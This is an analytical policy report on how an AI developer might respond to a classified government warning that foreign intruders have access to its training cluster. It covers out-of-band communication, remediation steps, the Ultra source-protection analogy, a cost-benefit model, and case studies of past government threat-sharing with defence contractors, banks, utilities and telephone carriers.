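The response team needs another way to talk, which security staff call an out-of-band channel. MITRE's *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2024), an entry in an American non-profit's catalogue of attacks and defences, recommends planning one in advance to replace the company's own chat during an incident. This might mean separate phones, accounts that do not use the company's login system, and a list of numbers on paper. Personal phones are a poor substitute. IT Brew's *An action plan when a cyberattack takes down comms*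 (2023) reports that Bryan Vorndran, then head of the FBI's cyber division, described chief executives who could not use their personal phones during an attack because they were flooded with automated calls and texts.

A separate channel also lets engineers check that an order is real. An intruder who has taken over the chief's email account might write, "Replace every key tonight and do not ask why." MITRE recommends confirming critical requests, such as password resets, by a separate route. An engineer who receives an unexplained order should call the chief back on a number he already has, and the chief should praise him for checking.

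If 40 people suddenly stop chatting about the cluster, though, the intruders may notice the silence. The team should use the channel every month for small matters, so that using it in a real emergency looks normal. The channel is also unclassified, so the chief cannot use it to name the account, however good its encryption.

The need to keep his reasons from the intruders explains why the chief will not write them down, but not fully why he will not share them on a walk with a lead engineer he has trusted for ten years. She may well notice this. He can only repeat that he gives reasons to as few people as possible, and it will help if he has treated her the same way before.

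### Removing the intruders and paying for it

Once the engineers have found the intrusion, they should resist the temptation to fix each problem as they find it. An intruder who loses one of three accounts can use the other two to create a fourth. The engineers therefore map the intrusion quietly and then remove all of it in one operation. Adapted from CISA's guidance to a training cluster, the operation might run as follows:

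1. Disconnect the cluster from the internet, apart from any transfers the company cannot do without and has checked.
2. Remove the hidden programs that the search found.
3. Rebuild the machines that the intruders altered, using software from a source they could not reach.
4. Replace every key and password, and watch for attempts to use the old ones.
5. Check that nobody has skipped a machine, then reconnect.

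The engineers' judgement matters most in the third step. CISA's rule is to rebuild a machine if the intruders changed anything on it, but rebuilding may be unnecessary if they only read data. On a busy cluster, only someone who knows the machines well can tell a malicious change from a colleague's hurried repair. NIST adds that if very skilled intruders have used methods the defenders don't fully understand, the company may have to replace the hardware, which would be difficult if it meant replacing thousands of scarce AI chips.

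The operation also needs the chief executive, because it will probably interrupt training. If a run uses 20,000 chips, each worth $2 an hour, a three-day halt costs about $2.9 million in idle chips. The run can resume from its last checkpoint, so the company loses time rather than finished work, but a chief executive will still want to know the reason for the halt.

This is a strong argument for finding shareable evidence before asking for a halt. The records of ckpt-sync-07 let the chief executive weigh $2.9 million against the theft of a model that may have cost far more to train, rather than rely only on his security chief's word and a description of the danger that any outsider could give. If the security chief cannot wait because the weights seem to be leaving the cluster now, he can show the chief executive the traffic that alarms him, since it is in the company's records.

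When there is no evidence yet, the head of security could do some of the work during the stops that engineers sometimes make anyway to change a run's settings or repair machines. He could also have asked for standing authority to halt runs long before the warning. NIST recommends giving people the authority that their part in an incident requires. A chief executive might let the head of security halt any training run for 24 hours, once or twice a year, without explanation. A day is too short to rebuild a cluster, but it may be long enough to disconnect it and replace the keys.

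Delaying a release is harder to justify, since customers and investors may notice, and the delay will not bring back stolen weights. The two good reasons to delay are that the intruders may have tampered with the model and that the release may copy its weights to many more machines while the intruders still have access. The engineers can investigate both without knowing about the warning. If they find that ckpt-sync-07 could write to the weights as well as read them, the chief has a technical reason to hold the release until someone has compared the files with a trusted copy.

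Under the CISA guidance, the security team finishes by telling senior leaders what it has done, what remains and how much risk is left. The decision to reconnect then depends on the leaders' confidence in the work. The security chief may know something that makes the remaining risk worse, and he should not sign a reassuring report he believes is wrong. He can limit the report to what the engineers checked and press the agency to brief the chief executive. If the agency lets him, he can also say plainly that the report is not his full assessment.

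### How unexplained orders fail

If the chief justifies the work with the FBI alert, the engineers may search the wrong place, spending two days looking for bursts of traffic and then reporting that all is well. NIST warns that a superficial search can make defenders underestimate an incident, which then continues on machines that nobody is watching. The chief can reduce this risk by specifying the result he wants instead of the threat. "For each of the 200 accounts, a named person must explain every new machine it has used" is less likely to lead to mistakes than "check for anything suspicious".

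If the search finds nothing, he can't tell the engineers that he has reason to think they missed something. He can have an outside firm repeat the search by another method, which is a normal precaution for something so valuable. Meanwhile, he can tell the agency what the first search covered and ask whether it still believes its warning. CISA told the agencies worst hit through SolarWinds to assume the intruders had the highest level of access unless they could confirm that all the relevant account activity was harmless. A developer that adopted a similar rule for its cluster could replace every key after an inconclusive search, without proof of an intrusion.

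The chief should set a rule for exceptions before the requests arrive, for instance that no account with access to weights gets a delay of more than 48 hours. Replacing the key of ckpt-sync-07 might interrupt the saving of checkpoints, so the team that owns it asks to wait until the training run ends in three weeks. The request is reasonable, and the chief may already have granted 14 like it. Refusing only this one would draw attention to the account, but granting it would let the intruders keep their key.

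Some engineers will undo the change because they don't know why it was made. Suppose a researcher cannot download her results because of the traffic limit, and the engineer on duty lifts it at midnight as a favour, meaning to restore it in the morning. If he had known about the intruders, he would have called someone first. An automatic alarm whenever anyone changes the limit would catch this. A quick, official way to approve large transfers would help prevent it, because the researcher would not need a favour.

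Staff may also guess the truth. An engineer might connect the chief's visit to the FBI with the sudden interest in accounts that read model weights, and ask which account the FBI named. The chief gives the answer he always gives, that he does not discuss such things. The engineer is free to investigate the company's logs, but if he posts his theory in the team's chat, the intruders may read it. The chief should therefore ask staff, before every search, to keep their theories off the company's systems. If a correct guess starts to spread, he should tell the agency quickly, because the agency's source may be in danger.

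Repeatedly ordering repairs without giving reasons also makes engineers less willing to help. A broad search nearly always finds something, such as forgotten accounts, keys that never expire or a folder that half the company can read. Telling the engineers about these findings afterwards gives them some evidence that their evening work was worthwhile, even when the chief cannot share the result he was waiting for.

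### Whether AI agents need less explanation

Reviewing all 3,000 service accounts at half an hour each would take 1,500 hours. The engineers narrow the list to avoid this work, but they need a reason each time they do. A hundred AI agents working at the same pace could review every account in 15 hours. The chief could then order a complete search without having to explain why some accounts should be checked and not others. This is probably the greatest advantage agents offer him, and it matters more than their willingness to work without a reason.

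He still cannot tell them the secret. An instruction to look closely at ckpt-sync-07 would put classified information on an unclassified computer, just as an email to an engineer would. The company's systems may store the instruction where engineers, and perhaps the intruders, could read it. A hint such as "concentrate on accounts that copy checkpoints" could also reveal the account if only a few do that. He can include the name in a list of all 3,000 accounts if the instructions for each are identical.

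Like the engineers, agents may not know that a team moved its work to new machines last Tuesday, and will then report the move as suspicious. But they can send the same questions to the owners of all 3,000 accounts, so no owner can tell from the questions which account matters. The agents should work from a separate copy of the logs and have no power to change anything on the cluster, because they also log in through service accounts, and intruders who controlled one of those accounts could alter the findings.

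Letting software act by itself is a harder choice. According to Constantin, the FBI wants companies to automate basic containment, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating systems, and have staff review it afterwards. A developer could automatically suspend any service account that reads weights from a machine it has not used before. If the rule suspended ckpt-sync-07, the engineers would see an ordinary alarm, and nobody would have to explain why the company had picked that account. But the suspension would also warn the intruders before the engineers had found their other ways in. That risk is worth taking to stop a fast automated attack, but the company might do better to slow the transfer and alert a person if the intruder is a patient spy.

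An AI system could use the warning itself if the company gave the agency a full copy of the cluster's logs. The agency could load them onto a classified network, where an approved model could examine them with the account name in its instructions. Because the logs contain information about employees, someone with the authority to release them would have to agree. The findings would also be classified, so the chief could not freely share them with his engineers. But they might help the agency choose a description that covers both the intruders' account and a hundred harmless ones, which it could then permit him to use.

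## Weighing the use of a warning against the protection of its source

An agency that believes its warning is correct may still ask a company not to act on it. If shutting down ckpt-sync-07 led the foreign service to the agency's source, the agency could no longer follow this intrusion. It would also lose everything else the source was revealing, which might include break-ins at three companies it has not yet warned.

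American officials call this problem intelligence gain/loss. Before an operation, they compare what it would achieve with the intelligence they would lose if the adversary worked out how they knew. Under US military doctrine, commanders should do this, as far as practicable, before they act on networks outside their own control. DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023) reports that, under the updated doctrine, they should still coordinate such operations with the intelligence agencies for this reason. When intruders are on the military's own networks, commanders may decide to watch them and restrict their movements before expelling them. An agency deciding what to let an AI developer do has to weigh the same things, although the doctrine doesn't govern that decision.

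The Second World War shows how valuable a source can be. In the second half of 1941, British codebreakers read the messages of German U-boats, and the navy steered convoys away from them. In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992), the official historian of British wartime intelligence, reports that monthly sinkings fell from 282,000 tons to 120,000 and that the decrypts saved about 350 ships. When the U-boats returned to the north Atlantic in autumn 1942, they were using a new cipher key that the British could not read, and losses on the convoy routes rose steeply until the codebreakers solved the key in December. Hinsley does not blame the new key on a careless Allied attack, so the episode is evidence of the harm from losing a source but does not show how governments lose them.

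### How the Allies acted on Ultra

Ultra was the British name for intelligence from the enemy's most important ciphers. An agreement between the British codebreakers and the US War Department (1943) contains the rules for using it and a warning that if the enemy came to suspect the source, the Allies would probably lose it for good on every front.

A commander could not take any action that the enemy might trace to Ultra alone, and a "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify risking the source. He could not attack a particular ship or land target that Ultra had revealed unless aircraft or ground troops had also carried out reconnaissance. His orders to subordinates could not give the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation. Pilots heard only details that they needed and that a reconnaissance flight or another ordinary source might have supplied.

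In his talk *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1993) explained how the Allies hid their use of ULTRA in the Mediterranean. Before attacking a supply ship, commanders placed an aircraft or submarine where it would sight the ship, without telling the crew why they were there. The crew then sent a sighting report that the Germans and Italians intercepted. At some stages of the war the Allies sank 40% to 60% of the ships sailing to North Africa. The enemy concluded that the British had 400 submarines in the area, when they had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when they had three aircraft.

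Ultra was harder to disguise in the Atlantic, because the Allies first used it there to avoid the U-boats, and no reconnaissance flight could explain why a convoy had failed to appear. The Germans noticed that they had more U-boats at sea but were seeing fewer convoys. So the British spread a story about miraculous radar through letters that captured U-boat men wrote home and through what British pilots said under German interrogation. A German inquiry considered whether the Enigma cipher machine was unsafe, but the cipher experts vouched for it and the inquiry blamed the radar. The cover story owed some of its success to German overconfidence. A modern intelligence service that routinely breaks into other people's systems may be quicker to suspect that its own have been compromised.

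USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a declassified review for the American board that oversaw communications intelligence, judged the later wartime rules sound. It relied heavily on reports from the officers who had applied those rules, and they were not neutral. But it also describes targets that needed no cover. When Allied aircraft were attacking villages behind the German lines every day, and a decrypt placed a German division in one of them, commanders added that village to the next list. A developer that already searches its service accounts on random dates is in a similar position, since one more search would give intruders little reason to suspect a warning.

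The same review shows that guarding a source too closely can keep its intelligence from being used. Early in the war, the British passed off their best decrypts as reports from secret agents, and some officials who didn't know the truth threw them away as worthless. The review also quotes the congressional inquiry into the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, whose majority found that American officials had apparently cared more about hiding their ability to read Japanese codes than about using what the messages said. As a result, many officials in Washington never heard the most relevant information, although the majority thought that paraphrasing the messages could have protected the source.

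### Where a company differs from a wartime command

A general who received Ultra intelligence could order ships and aircraft to act on it, whereas at the AI developer the security chief knows about the classified warning but the chief executive controls the money and the release date. A navy could also let some ships through to protect the source and sink others later, but a developer with one valuable unreleased model cannot let thieves take it and wait to stop the next theft.

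The reconnaissance flight worked because the enemy saw it, but the chief has to hide his search until the engineers are ready to remove the intruders. Letting the foreign service find an ordinary explanation, such as a search scheduled months earlier, helps only after that.

Allied intelligence staff could also use Ultra to choose between readings of weaker evidence. USCIB gives the example of German jets, which always seemed to fly when ordinary fighters were in the air. Radio traffic did not reveal what the fighters were doing. Ultra indicated that they were guarding the airfields while the jets took off and landed, so the staff could safely publish this as their own "guess". The chief cannot do the same without permission. If his engineers have two theories about a strange login and he picks the right one because of his briefing, he has passed on part of the warning.

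Britain's dealings with the Soviet Union are a closer parallel. The Soviets badly needed intelligence about German plans, but the British knew that the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers and might learn any secret sent to Moscow. According to Hinsley, the British sent summaries anyway and pretended that they came from senior German officers through Switzerland. Churchill wanted to share more, but the officials responsible for Ultra resisted. An agency has much the same problem when it warns a company whose email the intruders may be reading.

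The Allied governments also stood to lose both the ships and the source, so they could weigh one against the other. An AI developer loses money if someone steals its weights, but the government loses the source if the company's response exposes it. The two may each reason correctly about their own losses and still reach opposite decisions.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple model shows how much difference secrecy can make. Leaving the source aside for now, the company should act if

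p × e × L > C

Here p is the probability that the intruders will steal the weights if the company does nothing, and e is the chance that remediation stops such a theft. L is the loss the company avoids by stopping it, and C is the cost of remediation. Suppose L is $1 billion and C is $40 million. These figures and all the others in the calculations below are invented.

Dividing C by e × L gives the lowest probability of theft at which acting pays:

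| What the engineers have to work with | e | Acting pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| They know the reason | 0.8 | 5% |
| They do not know the reason | 0.3 | 13.3% |
| They do not know the reason, but first search for shareable evidence | 0.5 on average | 8% |

The last row assumes that, if a theft is under way, the search has a 40% chance of finding evidence that the engineers can discuss freely. If the search finds such evidence, e rises to 0.8. Otherwise, e stays at 0.3. The average is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5.

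If p is 10%, a company with informed engineers spends $40 million to avoid an expected loss of $80 million. With uninformed engineers, it avoids an expected loss of only $30 million, so it should not spend the money. The danger is the same in both cases, so secrecy alone reverses the decision. With the search, the company avoids an expected loss of $50 million and should go ahead.

The company can do better still by spending the $40 million in stages. Suppose $2 million of that pays for the search. If the engineers find evidence, the company spends the other $38 million knowing that the theft is real, for an expected net gain of $762 million. The search is then worth its cost whenever p is above about 0.7%. If p was 10% and the search finds nothing, p falls to about 6%, which is too low to justify the rest of the work with uninformed engineers. This assumes that the intruders do not finish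 copying during the search and that the engineers do not mistake a harmless account for a hostile one. Even so, it is a strong reason to search before deciding whether to spend the remaining $38 million.

The chief and the chief executive will also estimate p differently. The agency told the chief that intruders "probably" have access. If he takes that to mean 60% and thinks one in four such intrusions ends with stolen weights, his p is 15%, above every threshold in the table. The chief executive, who has heard nothing, might guess 3%, below all of them. Shareable evidence therefore gives the chief executive a reason to raise his estimate, as well as making the engineers more effective.

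### When the company and the government disagree

The government's possible loss can go into the same sum. Let q be the chance that the company's response exposes the source, and V the value of that source to the government. For the company and the government taken together, acting is worthwhile if

p × e × L > C + q × V

When the engineers are informed and p is 10%, the company expects to be $40 million better off by acting. If the source is worth $2 billion and the response has a 5% chance of exposing it, the government's expected loss is $100 million. Together they would be $60 million worse off, so the agency has a good case for asking the company to wait, even though the company wants to act.

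They break even if the chance of exposure is 2%. If a scheduled search or a public alert lowers that chance to 1% by giving the foreign service an ordinary explanation for the company's response, their combined gain is $20 million. Reconnaissance flights protected Ultra in the same way, by giving the Germans another explanation for Allied attacks.

The agency can use the same reasoning to decide whether to tell the engineers why they are being asked to act. At a p of 10%, raising e from 0.3 to 0.8 is worth $50 million to the company. If the source is worth $2 billion, telling them is worthwhile only if it adds less than 2.5 percentage points to the chance of exposure. Telling all 40 engineers could easily add more than that, though telling two might not. A tear line would probably raise both e and q by less.

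Sometimes the government will want action and the company won't. Suppose the theft would cost the company only $200 million, because customers would keep buying its products, but would cost everyone else $5 billion, because the thief could use the model to attack hospitals and power stations. With p at 10% and e at 0.5, the company would spend $40 million to save $10 million, and would sensibly refuse. Everyone else would save $250 million, well above the $100 million the government expects to lose by risking its source. The agency would have good reason to brief the chief executive, and the government might offer to pay for some of the work.

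### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows p with any precision. If the chief can only place it between 4% and 20%, the formula can't settle the decision, because he could justify either choice by picking a number in that range. The agency may have a better estimate that it can't share in full, but it probably doesn't know what a three-day halt costs the company or how much worse the engineers search when they don't know what they are looking for. The chief can tell the officer both, so that at least the agency has most of the numbers.

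The value of e also depends on timing. Waiting may do little harm while most of the files are still on the cluster, but once the last of them has been copied out, e is zero for that model. An agency that asks for a week's delay should therefore have some idea of how much has been copied, or the company should limit outgoing traffic while it waits.

Putting a dollar value on the source is reasonable when the source is an intercepted channel that the agency could pay to replace, but much less so when it is a person whom the foreign service might kill. Officials may then treat any serious risk of exposure as a reason to refuse, however much the company stands to lose.

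Some measures are worth taking without a warning. Suppose replacing every key once a year costs $2 million, and the chance of theft in an ordinary year is 1%. Even if the new keys would stop only three thefts in ten, they would save an expected $3 million, so the company should replace them. The $40 million in the formula should cover only the extra work that the warning prompts. A developer that already does the routine work will have less to change when a warning arrives, so its response will cost less and give the foreign service less reason to suspect that someone talked.

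## What companies in other industries did with government warnings

Knowing how often warned companies removed their intruders would help a company decide how much to spend on a warning, but no public figure exists. Some results are public, though, from more than a decade of warnings by American agencies to defence contractors, banks, power companies and telephone carriers. Most of those warnings differed from the one in the running example because they described tools that attackers were using against many companies, or attacks that the victims could already see.

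| Case | Who heard the warning | What they could pass on | Publicly known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors, 2011 | Cleared staff at contractors or their internet carriers | Nothing to uncleared colleagues | Filters stopped some attacks, most of which the companies could already recognise |
| Banks, 2013 | Security officers and executives, cleared for one day | Undisclosed | None |
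| Power companies, 2023 and 2024 | Utilities in a monitoring programme | Unclassified reports | No count of intrusions found |
| Telephone carriers, 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Carriers said they had contained the intruders |
| Democratic National Committee, 2015 | A help-desk contractor | All of it | A brief search, then months of delay |
| Littleton, Massachusetts, 2023 | A small utility's managers | All of it, as far as is known | The utility removed the intruders |

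### Defence contractors and the NSA's signatures

A signature is a pattern that security software uses to recognise a known malicious file or message. In May 2011 the Pentagon began a trial in which the NSA gave classified signatures to defence contractors, or to the internet carriers that served them. According to ExecutiveGov, the carriers quarantined incoming emails that matched a signature and redirected traffic bound for malicious websites. Most of the contractors' employees were therefore protected without learning any classified information.

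In the first official account of the trial, in August 2011, deputy defence secretary William Lynn said it had already produced hundreds of new signatures and stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions at about 20 companies (DVIDS, *Sharing Intelligence Helps Contractors Strengthen Cyber Defenses*, 2011). The trial was then halfway through its planned 90 days, and Lynn hoped to bring in more companies.

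Carnegie Mellon University then evaluated the trial for the Pentagon and reached a less favorable conclusion. The trial had detected 52 cases of malicious activity, but only two were detected using NSA data that the companies did not already have. The Pentagon gave the study to Congress without publishing it, so these figures come from a report in *The Washington Post*, which ExecutiveGov repeats. The Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*, another summary of press coverage, says the study described the early signatures as "stale when deployed".

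The closest source to a primary record is the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on U.S. Strategic Command and U.S. Cyber Command* (2012). Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, said at the hearing that, according to the study, the NSA had supplied few signatures that the companies did not already know. He added that in many cases the companies had caught advanced attackers with methods that did not rely on signatures and that the NSA probably did not know about.

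Lynn's figure of hundreds of intrusions is hard to reconcile with the study's 52 cases. The two figures may measure different things, since one attacker may send hundreds of emails, or Lynn may have been too optimistic.

General Keith Alexander, who ran both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, replied to Levin that the researchers had looked at the trial early on. He said that government and industry each saw attacks that the other missed, and that they were talking more because of the trial. This is a fair answer to the complaint about stale signatures, since better procedures could fix them, but he gave no later figures to show that the NSA's share of the detections had risen.

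Reuters' *Decision on expanding cyber defense program due in March* (2012) reports a more modest claim from Eric Rosenbach, the Pentagon's senior cyber official. He said most partnerships between government and business added little to security, but this one had shown it could provide some extra protection. He called it one more tool for managing risk.

Though few, the two extra detections may have been valuable if either stopped the theft of an aircraft design. The count also excludes attacks that nobody detected. The 17 contractors included the largest American weapons makers, which had some of the best security staff in the country. The study concluded that companies with weaker defences stood to gain more.

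The study is good evidence that bulk lists of classified signatures add little to strong defences, but poor evidence about a warning of one particular intrusion, like the one in the running example. The contractors already had most of the signatures because attackers reuse their tools, so a company may find the same malicious file before the NSA reports it, or buy the signature from a security firm. No firm sells the information that a foreign service is using ckpt-sync-07, and the security chief's engineers would already have closed the account if they had known.

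### The end of classified filtering

The Department of Homeland Security took over the government's relations with the carriers in January 2012, and the trial grew into the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services programme. CISA shut the programme down in December 2023, so an AI developer can no longer join.

CISA decided that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff "than any assumed successes warranted", according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which the internal watchdogs of seven departments and agencies compiled. CISA therefore moved to an unclassified service and shared no classified indicators in 2024. The word "assumed" suggests that, after more than a decade, the agency still had no good measure of what the classified indicators had achieved.

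The NSA reached a different conclusion about the defence industry. It offers contractors non-public intelligence reports and a service that blocks connections to malicious websites. In *Cybersecurity Services* (2024), a leaflet promoting the offer, the NSA counts 4 billion blocked instances of malicious or suspicious activity, more than 140 million of them from indicators it had provided. That is roughly 3.5%, close to the share in the 2011 trial, but the two percentages should not be compared too closely because a blocked connection is much less significant than a detected attack. The leaflet does not include the number of blocks that prevented a theft. Any company with an active Pentagon contract may apply, which would include some AI developers.

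### A theft that the NSA watched

Alexander mentioned a case at the same hearing much closer to the running example. American officials saw on foreign networks that an adversary was trying to take about three gigabytes of data from a defence contractor. They then had to find someone at the company and tell them to stop it. Alexander compared this to posting a letter about an attack moving at network speed.

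He did not name the contractor or say how much of the warning its staff could repeat or whether they stopped the transfer. He was using the story to argue for rules that would let his own command interrupt thefts in progress, so he had a reason to stress how slow a warning was. Even so, it is a senior official's public account of an agency abroad noticing a theft before it was over, which is what an AI developer would hope for.

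The time available to stop a theft depends heavily on the size of the files. At 100 megabits per second, copying three gigabytes out of a network takes four minutes, so the contractor had almost no chance of stopping it unless the intruders were copying slowly. A terabyte of model weights takes more than 300 times as long, so a process that was far too slow for the contractor might still warn an AI developer in time.

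### Banks that heard a secret for a day

From September 2012, attackers repeatedly flooded American banks' websites with traffic until customers could not use them. By 10 April 2013 the FBI had counted more than 200 attacks on 46 institutions, according to *DDoS attacks on U.S. institutions to continue* (2013), a notice from NAFCU, a credit union association. American intelligence officials blamed Iran.

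That April the FBI gave scores of bank security officers and executives one-day clearances. They went to more than 40 FBI field offices and joined a classified video conference about "who was behind the keyboards", Richard McFeely, the FBI official in charge of cyber cases, said in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2013). He would not say what the banks had been told or whether Iran was responsible. In June he told a Senate committee that the briefings had reached executives from 40 banks, according to American Banker's *FBI Gave 40 Bankers Classified Cyberattack Briefings*.

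The briefings show that the FBI can clear dozens of people quickly when it wants to, but not that any bank changed its defences because of what its executives heard. The banks already knew they were under attack and had spent millions of dollars keeping their websites running. Learning who was responsible might have helped executives judge how long the attacks would last and how much more to spend, but engineers filtering the traffic needed to know which computers it was coming from.

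The government supplied that information separately. The FBI and Homeland Security shared 130,000 internet addresses used in the attacks with 129 other countries, and FBI officials said the bulletins had helped some of those countries clean infected machines. An FBI bulletin in spring 2013 also described the network of hijacked servers and warned that the attackers kept changing their programs. The public record shows more benefit from the unclassified addresses than from the secret briefing. An AI developer's security chief would have the opposite problem, because the classified information he hears would be the detail his engineers need.

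McFeely admitted that the FBI had been "terrible" at keeping victims informed, and said it was now doing the opposite. The one-day clearances were part of that change, but they remained unusual. In 2023 the FBI authorised only 12 clearances for sharing cyber threat information with people in the private sector. In 2024 it started 19, seven of which were still under investigation when the inspectors general reported. Homeland Security authorised 256 in 2023 and 396 in 2024, which it has to spread across all the industries it helps to protect.

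### Power companies that let the government look

The electricity industry's Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program collects data from devices at the edge of each participating company's network, instead of sending secrets to the company. Analysts working for the Department of Energy, who have access to government intelligence, examine the data and send reports back to the industry. According to the inspectors general, the department shared no classified indicators with companies in 2023 or 2024, so the utilities' engineers could read what they received.

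This arrangement suits a company with few cleared staff, because the analysts keep the secret and the company only has to send them its data. An analyst who finds a connection to a foreign service's server still has to describe the problem in words the agency is willing to release.

On a training cluster, the devices would have the same limitation as Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. They sit at the edge of the network, so they could not detect what ckpt-sync-07 was doing inside it.

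The inspectors general describe the programme in a few lines and do not say how many intrusions it has found or how many of those the utilities would have missed. They record one complaint from the Department of Energy that its industry partners were tired of receiving so many indicators with so little explanation of what they meant.

### Telephone carriers and Salt Typhoon

Security researchers gave the name Salt Typhoon to a group of Chinese state hackers who broke into large American telephone and internet carriers, a campaign that became public in autumn 2024. The government has not published who at each carrier it told, when, or how much of the warning was classified. Otherwise, this should be the best case for studying a warning, since the intruders were skilled spies who sought information and tried to stay hidden.

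Mondaq's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September, But Then What*, written by lawyers who favour renewing the 2015 information-sharing law, says that companies, the FBI and other agencies contained the intruders in the United States by working together. It adds that the FBI praised this cooperation and that 80 other countries received information about the campaign. AT&T and Verizon said in December 2024 that they had dealt with the intrusions on their networks.

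All of these people had reasons to call the response a success. The lawyers wanted Congress to renew the law, the FBI was describing its own work, and the carriers had customers to reassure. The Cyber Safety Review Board, an independent government panel, was investigating, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 before they had finished. The carriers probably removed many of the intruders, but it is unclear whether that work was started by a government warning or by the carriers' own staff and suppliers.

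### Two telephone calls from the FBI

A warning can fail even if nobody has to keep it secret. In September 2015 an FBI agent called the Democratic National Committee to say that hackers linked to the Russian government had broken into at least one of its computers. The switchboard transferred him to the help desk, where a contractor looked up the hackers' nickname online and quickly searched the logs. In an internal memo that became public in December 2016, the contractor explained that he had no way of telling the call from a prank.

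The agent called again several times over the following weeks. The committee's leaders did not grasp the problem until the following spring, when they hired a security firm. By then a second group of Russian hackers was inside the network, and that group stole the emails that WikiLeaks published that summer.

In November 2023 the FBI called the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts, about an intrusion by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that breaks into American infrastructure. Government staff then visited the utility. Dragos, a security company working for the utility, helped investigate and found that the intruders had been there for more than 300 days. The utility removed them and changed the layout of its network. Most of what is known comes from the utility and from Dragos, which sells this kind of help and published the case as advertising.

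Neither organisation needed anyone with a clearance, so secrecy cannot explain why one acted and the other delayed. Part of the reason is probably that the Littleton warning reached people who could spend money and change the network, while the help-desk contractor could do neither and did not get his superiors to treat his warning as urgent. The visit also removed any doubt that the callers were genuine. The government had also publicly described Volt Typhoon six months earlier, so a manager in Littleton could read about the group and see why it might target a small utility.

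The comparison is limited because the two calls came eight years apart, and companies had become much more alert to foreign hackers in the meantime. Still, it points to two things the cleared security chief should be able to provide. He knows the warning is real because he heard it in a secure room, and he is senior enough to start work on it. But he cannot give his engineers the same certainty, so his unexplained order may look to them a little like the call to the help desk.

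### What the inspectors general found

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015 to encourage companies and agencies to exchange information about threats. The act protects companies from some lawsuits when they share indicators in the approved way. It also requires inspectors general to report every two years on how agencies carry it out, including whether agencies classify information properly and what stops them from sharing it.

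The December 2025 report covers 2023 and 2024. Overall, it found that sharing had improved, and that agencies had sound policies and had properly classified the indicators they shared in classified form. It makes no recommendations. Its list of barriers is more useful to an AI developer than these findings.

- The Treasury said that threat information from other agencies was typically classified, which greatly reduced its practical value. When agencies did declassify it, they often left out the context.
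- The Commerce and Justice Departments could not use indicators from classified sources to protect their unclassified systems, because they had no means of transferring them.
- One part of the Pentagon sometimes waited weeks for enough information to act on. The Treasury's security centre received some of CISA's information weeks or months after the attackers had been active.

The government departments that made these complaints have thousands of cleared employees, secure rooms and classified networks. If the Treasury struggles to turn a secret indicator into something its defenders can use, a company with one cleared employee should expect more difficulty. If a warning arrived months late, the company could probably only learn from it that its weights had already been stolen.

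The problem with unclassified sharing is instead that much of the data is hard to use. CISA runs a free automatic feed of threat indicators, and the number that Homeland Security received through it rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024. The Commerce Department complained that many lacked the context needed to tell whether they still mattered. The Justice Department found that the more data it took in, the more work it took to organise. The inspectors general count indicators and clearances because Congress told them to, but readers can't tell from either count whether a company found an intruder.

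Some companies are reluctant to cooperate or share information for reasons unrelated to secrecy. According to the Justice Department, they fear that working with law enforcement will harm their business or lead to action by regulators, or that exchanging information with competitors will break antitrust law.

The Act was meant to ease those fears, but companies can no longer be sure it will stay in force. It first expired on 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown. Congress revived it on 12 November, and it lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The law firm notes that these short renewals make it hard for companies to plan. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* gives the next expiry date as 30 September 2026.

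*Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) reported that the House of Representatives had approved an extension of the Act to 11 December 2026. If the Senate and the president agreed, the Act's protections last until that date; if not, they ended in September. A developer's lawyers need to check which happened before the company relies on the protections.

Whether the Act is in force does not affect who may hear a classified warning, because its procedures do not change the rules on classified information. The Act's status matters when the security chief wants to send information back to the agency. Suppose the agency asks for the cluster's connection records to check its suspicion. If the Act is in force, the company's lawyer can consider its protections before agreeing. If it has lapsed, a cautious lawyer may want several days to decide, and the security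 chief cannot explain why that is too long.

### Why technology companies doubted the secrets

In March 2015, American officials complained to CNBC that Silicon Valley companies were not getting security clearances for enough of their senior executives. The officials said clearances would let the government speak freely about intelligence in time to stop an attack from spreading. One former intelligence official remembered company boards of earlier generations as more willing to cooperate.

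*Choking the Security State with Its Own Bottleneck* (2015), a post on the blog emptywheel, quotes a different explanation that a Silicon Valley executive gave CNBC. The executive said that the government classified too much, that its intelligence was of "relatively low value" to technology companies, that the paperwork for a clearance was a nightmare, and that the investigation took far too long. The post, from a blog persistently critical of the intelligence agencies, adds that people with clearances must also keep secrets under threat of prison. It questions why anyone would agree to that when the government wanted more from the companies than it could offer them.

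Alex Stamos, then head of security at Yahoo, had a related objection. He thought the government talked so much about sharing information because it was easy. He would rather it cancelled one F-35 fighter and spent the money on rewards for people who find flaws in widely used free software.

The officials and the executive spoke anonymously, so it is impossible to know what intelligence they meant. But people inside government have supported much of the executive's case. *Information-Sharing with the Private Sector* (Chinn, Furches and Woodward, 2014), an article in an American military journal, described a systemic tendency to overclassify cyber threat reports. CISA later gave up classified indicators because of their cost. Knake, who wanted more sharing, conceded in his paper for the Council on Foreign Relations that companies often found the government's intelligence irrelevant, because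 the hackers who attacked them might not be the ones who attacked agencies and the military.

Knake's explanation applies less well to an AI developer that a foreign intelligence service has chosen as a target. Agencies like the NSA already follow those services closely, so what they know is more likely to be relevant.

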